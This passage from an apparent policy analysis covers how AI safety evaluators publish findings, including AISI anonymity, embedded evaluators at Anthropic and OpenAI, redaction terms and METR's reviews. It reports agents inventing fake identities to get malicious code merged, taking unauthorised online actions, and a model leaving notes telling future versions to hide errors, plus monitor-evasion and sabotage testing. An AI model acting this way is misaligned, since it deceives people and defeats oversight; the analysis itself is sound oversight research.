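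The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses no colours but plots many results against the date of a model's release. Companies announce those dates, and few leading models come out in the same month. Pooling more than 30 systems therefore hides each model's identity much less than readers might expect.

In the summer of 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with weakened safeguards and permitted internet access. Liu and Gold (2026) reported in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that one agent invented several identities to persuade human reviewers to put malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It did not say which company's agent was responsible, according to The Insider's Russian-language account, *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании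 фальшивых личностей*.

AISI did, however, publish the number of unauthorised actions taken by each company's agents, 17 for Anthropic's and two for OpenAI's. If each of the 19 was equally likely to be the worst, there was already an 89% chance that an Anthropic agent was responsible for it. OpenAI then explained that, in both of its cases, the agent had gone online in ways its instructions prohibited. That left only Anthropic, which confirmed that the agent behind the worst action was its own.

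OpenAI had good reason to describe its own two actions, since this could clear its name. This is a small example of the unraveling Milgrom described. The criticism also became more specific once the name was public. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argued that the deception showed Anthropic had less control over its models than it believed.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by trying to identify the unnamed companies in its own report before publishing it. For each unnamed finding, it can check the companies' public documents and count how many companies the finding could describe. If only one or two fit, it can remove a date, make the description vaguer or ask the company for permission to name it. It can also use a new label for each finding, so that readers cannot link findings about the same company. All of these steps except naming the company make the report less informative. With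 only four companies, each has a 25% chance of being the one described, even if the finding is perfectly disguised. If readers are likely to work out the name anyway, naming the company from the start is fairer to the others.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Two older industries faced the same choice and settled it differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits countries rather than airlines, checking whether each government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to keep its aviation industry safe. When ICAO began these assessments in the 1990s, they were voluntary and the full reports were confidential. ICAO's members made the audits compulsory from 1999. At first only the audited country received the full report and other members received a short summary, but from 2005 ICAO opened the full reports to all members.

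The public was the last to get access to countries' results. At a conference in Montreal in 2006, the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that countries should let ICAO publish information about their results on its website. Each country still had to consent, but ICAO would publish the names of those that had not consented by March 2008. ICAO now publishes scores for individual countries.

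This worked partly because everyone knew that ICAO audited all its members. A country that withheld consent could not pretend that nobody had examined it, whereas an AI developer can after a secret evaluation. Other governments can also restrict flights by a country's airlines if its results are bad. Any loss of candour from publication probably matters little to ICAO, because its auditors can check much of what they need, such as whether a law exists or how many inspectors a country employs, without relying on officials to volunteer their mistakes.

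Nuclear operators keep reviews of their plants confidential. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) ten years later, after Chernobyl. Both send teams that include experienced staff from other plants to watch people work, interview them and recommend improvements. The plant's management receives the report. The reviewers depend heavily on candour, because an engineer who skipped a safety check may be the only person who knows about it.

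INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, some of its reports on safety incidents on condition that the regulator would not release them. When a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain the reports, INPO argued in court that publication would make its sources less candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep the reports confidential, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

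INPO doesn't show its reviews to the public, but they still put pressure on companies. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. METR's pilot gave each company a private report, but a private report creates much less pressure if the company's rivals, insurers and regulators never see it.

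Confidential review suits nuclear power for reasons that apply only partly to AI. An accident at one plant can turn the public against every plant, so each operator wants the others to be safe. American electricity companies also mostly served separate areas when they founded INPO, so they had few secrets to keep from one another. AI developers have some interest in one another's safety, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict regulation for all. But they compete for the same customers, and much of what an evaluator needs to see is valuable to a rival. In 2011, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar difficulty when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies also worry about revealing secrets to competitors.

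The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its own inspection findings and can shut down a reactor, so the public doesn't rely on INPO's secret reports alone for protection. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its managers have time to act on a confidential recommendation before the reviewers return about two years later. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Households rarely choose which reactor supplies their electricity, so they lose little by not seeing the grades, whereas people and businesses choose between AI models every day.

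ICAO's experience is easier to apply to AI. An evaluator could first give developers private reports, set a date for publishing named results, and then list any developer that withheld its consent. But ICAO's members had accepted compulsory audits before it listed anyone, and very few countries could do without membership. A developer that dislikes the date can stop volunteering, so an evaluator without legal powers would need several large developers to commit to the date together, before any of them had seen its results.

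## What evaluators working inside the companies may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a public promise about publication. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices. According to Reuters, he said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

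Both promises left much unspecified. If an evaluator found that a company's monitors would miss most attempts at sabotage, the company could let the evaluator publish that conclusion, remove every test result behind it, and still claim to have kept its promise. OpenAI also qualified its promise from the start. It said that assessors should control their findings, but that companies should be able to protect sensitive information, and that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing begins.

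In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that evaluators had also argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

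Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, did not meet that last condition. It is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. A right to publish does little for that trust if the evaluator's parent company could lose other business with the company being evaluated.

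### What the companies wanted in October

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed more flexible with some evaluators, although only one person described this change. Reuters reported no similar shift at OpenAI.

One of the sources said the companies were discussing two precautions against leaks to rivals. Employees might watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might not be allowed to work at another at the same time.

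Either precaution could make an evaluation worse. An engineer is less likely to admit skipping a safety check with a colleague listening. A ban on working for two companies would do particular harm if it covered whole organisations, because few can do this work and none could then compare developers from the inside. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so any such ban must apply only to individuals, if it applies at all.

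Reuters also saw language from existing contracts that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies typically impose this restriction on firms they work with. How much it restricts an evaluator depends on the definition of "confidential". If the definition is as broad as the one in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, a company can refuse consent for most of the facts in an evaluator's report, so it hardly needs a right to approve the full text.

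This may explain why OpenAI's reply seemed to contradict Reuters's sources. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. All three statements could be true of a contract that an evaluator would describe as giving OpenAI strict control.

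Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". Even an evaluator whose contract lets it publish freely may soften a report if it wants the company to invite it back.

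### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

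METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, meaning risks that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. METR's staff can therefore hear about problems that nobody would have thought to include in documents for outsiders.

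Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require redactions within narrow categories, which the company fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. But NDTV lists almost the same items as things METR may not see, so if these were the only categories, METR would rarely have anything to redact. Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's November report. If the same terms applied to that report, the categories are probably broader than these examples.

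METR can also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. For example, it could write that Anthropic had removed a figure about training, that the figure mattered to the conclusion, and that METR saw no good reason for removing it. Readers would then know to be wary, even without seeing the figure. Anthropic would have to decide whether keeping the figure secret was worth a public argument.

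Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. This is a reasonable concern, but architecture can directly affect risk. For example, a model whose design let it reason at length without writing anything down would be much harder to monitor. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the matter justifies it. It also limits leaks by isolating the embedded team, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

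Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR works in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation.

Anthropic also says that an embedded evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR comes close to meeting this standard. It cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use free access to the companies' models. Accenture falls far short of the standard. Anthropic describes its partnerships other than the one with METR as early, with more limited access and publication rights.

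The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio says in its principles that it controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports, and that developers see them in advance only to identify confidential business information. Anthropic's right of approval does not necessarily conflict with this, because SecureBio can refuse to change a report even if Anthropic then blocks its publication. But blocking the report would be worse for readers than redacting it.

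Developers have some reason to require new evaluators to get approval before publishing. A firm that has never worked inside a developer may not recognise a trade secret, and a mistake in a report on biological weapons could be dangerous. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. An evaluator hoping for these has a reason to avoid offending the company while the company can also block its report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by setting a date when the approval requirement ends, whatever the evaluator finds.

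### What METR asked for

METR published its own principles, "Our approach to working with AI companies", on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. NDTV reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

If interviews were private, the observers that the companies had been discussing could not attend them. Disclosing limits on access is as important as disclosing redactions, because redactions do not cover material the evaluator never saw. If a company shows METR four of its six monitoring systems, a complete, unredacted report on those four can still mislead readers who do not know about the other two. METR said that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

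METR also explained in October what access it needs to run experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Without this access, METR's freedom to publish would matter much less, because an evaluator who can only read the results of the company's own experiments cannot run better ones that might contradict them.

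METR's recent experience helps explain the request for timely publication. METR finished a review at OpenAI on 11 August, and the public first read about the findings ten weeks later, on 22 October.

### The monitoring review at OpenAI

Between 21 July and 11 August, before either company had made its pledge, METR and Redwood Research carried out that review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, one researcher from each organisation had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and in the security restrictions on its agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified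 this.

The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, a stricter condition than in some of their previous evaluations.

OpenAI had good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private in August, because they described weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving agent might exploit. That reason was weaker by October if the fixes had worked, though nobody outside the company had checked them. The restriction on disclosing redactions is much harder to defend, because an attacker would have learned nothing from a statement that OpenAI removed two passages from the summary and that neither affected the conclusions.

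The same two evaluators had more freedom in their report on the Hugging Face incident, which they investigated that summer. They said that OpenAI had redacted non-public information, that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They could also describe problems with access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits, and it supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators pointed out gaps.

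METR and Redwood also acknowledged holding back, though no contract required it. They said they did not want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but readers cannot know what a less cautious evaluator would have written.

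The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said the monitoring review's findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape its later work with METR and others.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns a lot from its employees, who have to feel safe talking. On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were all safety researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

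Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

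Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers' joint letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

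OpenAI disputed this account. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it would forgive good-faith mistakes. It generally keeps employment matters private, and it did not say what the researchers had disclosed or to whom.

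Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to a respected nonprofit. But the effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, and the easiest way to stay safe is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could help by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an embedded evaluator, which it could do without discussing the three cases.

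Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR was one of the four organisations it named in November. But OpenAI agreed to narrower work than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company told NPR that the four evaluators can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Each evaluator has a different task and different access.

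METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results on many tasks, and it may learn to cheat or hide mistakes if that earns more reward. METR will see versions of the model from different points in the run, records of its attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can design new experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. The two have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

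Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. According to Mother Jones, it will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. An outsider is well placed to notice a missing test, but Transluce may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has left relevant models, documents or researchers off the approved list.

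Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The public should not expect an independent assessment from Goodfire, though OpenAI may well benefit from its help.

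### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Apollo Research described its terms in more detail than the other three. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study "subversion", in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. There is already evidence of such behavior. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors from users.

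Apollo will check four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any question Apollo could not assess. Apollo committed to both reports before it had any results, which is valuable because outsiders will know if one is missing. Goodfire has promised findings "as the collaboration progresses", so outsiders could not tell if it left one out.

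OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens OpenAI's intellectual property. It has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods, which limits its reports even before any redaction. If a model attempted subversion in a month outside the agreed period, Apollo could accurately report that it had found no attempts.

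OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Suppose Apollo concludes from an unreleased model's reward scores that one type of training task rewarded models for hiding mistakes. OpenAI could have the scores removed as confidential and leave the conclusion in place, so readers could not check the conclusion against the scores.

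The protection for unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce, because almost every fact about an unreleased model's training is confidential anyway. But if OpenAI keeps reward scores that support its claims and removes the same kind of scores when they undermine those claims, Apollo could point this out when it explains the effect of the redactions.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

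This clause sensibly guards against errors, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a report that treated a casual remark as fact could be badly wrong. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone turned off a monitor for a week in August, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's records and publish what it finds. It needs OpenAI's statement only if it cannot find such evidence.

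How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose Apollo asks for 20 attestations, 16 about harmless facts and four about embarrassing ones. If OpenAI attests to 15 of the harmless facts and only one of the embarrassing ones, three of its four refusals (75%) concern embarrassing facts, and readers would be right to see a refusal as a bad sign. But if OpenAI refuses half of each kind, only two of its 10 refusals (20%) concern embarrassing facts. That is the same share as among all the requests, so readers learn nothing from a refusal about whether the fact was embarrassing. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

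A request for attestation may also reveal a source. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If only two people on that list knew about the monitor, OpenAI can easily guess who mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an employee might reasonably prefer not to mention it. The risk is smaller when Apollo can find the evidence itself, because it then doesn't need to ask.

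Under the published terms, an Anthropic engineer can mention a problem to METR as they would to any colleague, and METR can publish it unless it falls into one of the redaction categories. At OpenAI, an engineer who is not on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

### How OpenAI's terms compare with its pledge

Critics objected mostly to the evaluators' limited access, not the publication terms. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors "really get employee-level access", and he called Altman's September pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.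 None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. Readers can check this criticism against the evaluators' own announcements.

Mowshowitz was more positive. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to the full commitment rather than be a retreat from it.

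In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

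"Employee-like access" is a poor description of these terms, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without checking a list. Four months is also a short commitment. A company can reasonably start small and improve later, particularly if it worries about leaks, but that is not what Altman promised. OpenAI has kept its promise of editorial independence somewhat better. Apollo writes its own conclusions, OpenAI has agreed not to suppress them for being unfavourable, and readers can learn when a redaction or a refusal has weakened them. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring review.

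### The terms side by side

The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from earlier in 2026 for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who approves publication | What the developer may remove | Whether the evaluator may disclose removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | No company approves the report; each approves the use of its own non-public facts | Its own non-public information | Yes, in a redaction statement |
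| METR and Redwood's monitoring review at OpenAI | Both sides agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Potentially the whole report, by refusing approval | Not specified |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No approval needed | Material that Anthropic redacts; categories not specified | Yes, and may challenge them |
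| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | No approval needed | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged information | Yes, and may say whether they were justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; facts from staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including refusals to attest |
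| OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Evaluators publish after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information | Yes for major redactions, according to OpenAI's description of its standard practice |

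## Redaction and what readers can still check

When Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators into their offices in 2026, both companies kept a right to redact the evaluators' reports. The number of words a company removes matters less than which claims those words supported and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing.

### From the draft to the public version

An evaluator that writes its own report sends a draft to the developer, whose staff mark what they want removed. The contract sets the permitted grounds for removal, which can be very broad. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a study of how much AI speeds up its research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The narrow categories agreed for embedded evaluators did not apply because this study was separate from METR's embedded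 work.

The evaluator can object to a cut and suggest a milder change, such as rounding a figure or describing a method more loosely. If the developer insists, the evaluator has to publish the shortened text or nothing. In this study, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

The developer and the evaluator keep the full text, and they can agree to show it to a regulator or a board. When the developer writes the report itself, it can usually leave things out without anyone's agreement, and outsiders can judge the cuts only if the developer shows them the full version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August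 2026 report.

### Conclusions, evidence and the cut itself

Suppose an evaluator writes, "The company's monitors missed 31 of 50 planted acts of sabotage, so we consider them inadequate." The company could shorten this in several ways.

| What the company removes | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| The conclusion | "The monitors missed 31 of 50 planted acts of sabotage." |
| The evidence | "We consider the monitors inadequate. (Test results redacted.)" |
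| The evidence and the note about it | "We consider the monitors inadequate." |
| The whole finding, leaving a note | "(One finding about monitoring redacted.)" |
| The whole finding, leaving no note | Nothing |

Removing only the conclusion does little harm here, because anyone can see that missing 62% of sabotage is bad. Removing the evidence does more harm, because readers can no longer tell whether the monitors missed 31 of 50 attempts (a 95% interval of 48% to 74%) or 3 of 5 (23% to 88%), or judge whether the planted attempts were realistic.

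If the company removes the whole finding and leaves no note, readers will probably assume that nobody tested the monitors. A ban on disclosing redactions, as in OpenAI's summer monitoring review, is therefore worse than an ordinary right to redact.

Even a very short note about a redaction can be useful. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", between appendices on the company's protection levels and the security of its model weights. Readers cannot see the appendix's title or length, but they know it exists and can ask someone who has read it.

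### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues how dangerous its models are overall. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot version in October, on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The company disclosed that it had redacted some text, and it included reviews by METR and one of its own teams.

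METR had read drafts with and without the redactions. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Readers couldn't see the missing text, but they had the opinion of a reviewer outside Anthropic who had seen it.

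In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version containing five passages that the public version left out. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix explaining how they differed. It thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about automated research (METR, 2026). It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

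Anthropic also gave METR a non-public document for this review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists its contents, which included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR did not review whether leaving such evidence out of the public report was appropriate. Material that was never in the report leaves no redaction for readers to notice, so an outsider who approves every redaction may still not have considered everything the public is missing.

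METR distinguishes these reviews from a full assessment, in which the evaluator decides what evidence it needs and builds its own case about the risk. A reviewer starts from the developer's argument and looks for errors and gaps. In the May review, for example, METR showed that Anthropic's argument was weak, but the conclusion may have been true, and readers still did not know how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

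Readers can follow most of a review, because the developer is publishing most of the argument being reviewed anyway. But an evaluator building its own case wants unpublished internal data, which is what a developer most wants to redact.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's claim that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

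Doubling the pace of progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. As Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

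METR read a private version of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

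The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, and 1.97 came from a single indicator. But a reader who learns only that the factor is below 2 might reasonably guess 1.5, at which two years of progress take 16 months instead of the just over 12 they take at 1.97. The reader also would not know that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed 2.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

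Anthropic checked its own draft by giving its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and was favourable overall, but included three criticisms, one of which was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record". Anthropic published the criticisms. A review like this is a quick way to look for omissions, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the model.

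### Eleven weeks of access

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, METR got most of the data it asked for, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the history of efficiency improvements and staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share. METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

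METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The public version appeared on 5 November.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

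Readers can see a good part of the evidence for this. Anthropic combines many test scores into one index, its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, equivalent to the index gaining 10 points a year before and 19 a year since. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two of METR's warnings. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are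 easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

The estimate included three unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that these were not Anthropic's internal code names. METR could still publish roughly when their training finished. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a lower estimate of 1.7, without data from the newest models.

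From the public evidence alone, a careful reader would thus reach a conclusion about speed close to METR's. The redacted evidence may have made METR more confident, but its estimate stayed close to what the index shows.

Readers have to rely on METR much more for the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it stressed how uncertain this was. 80,000 Hours points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

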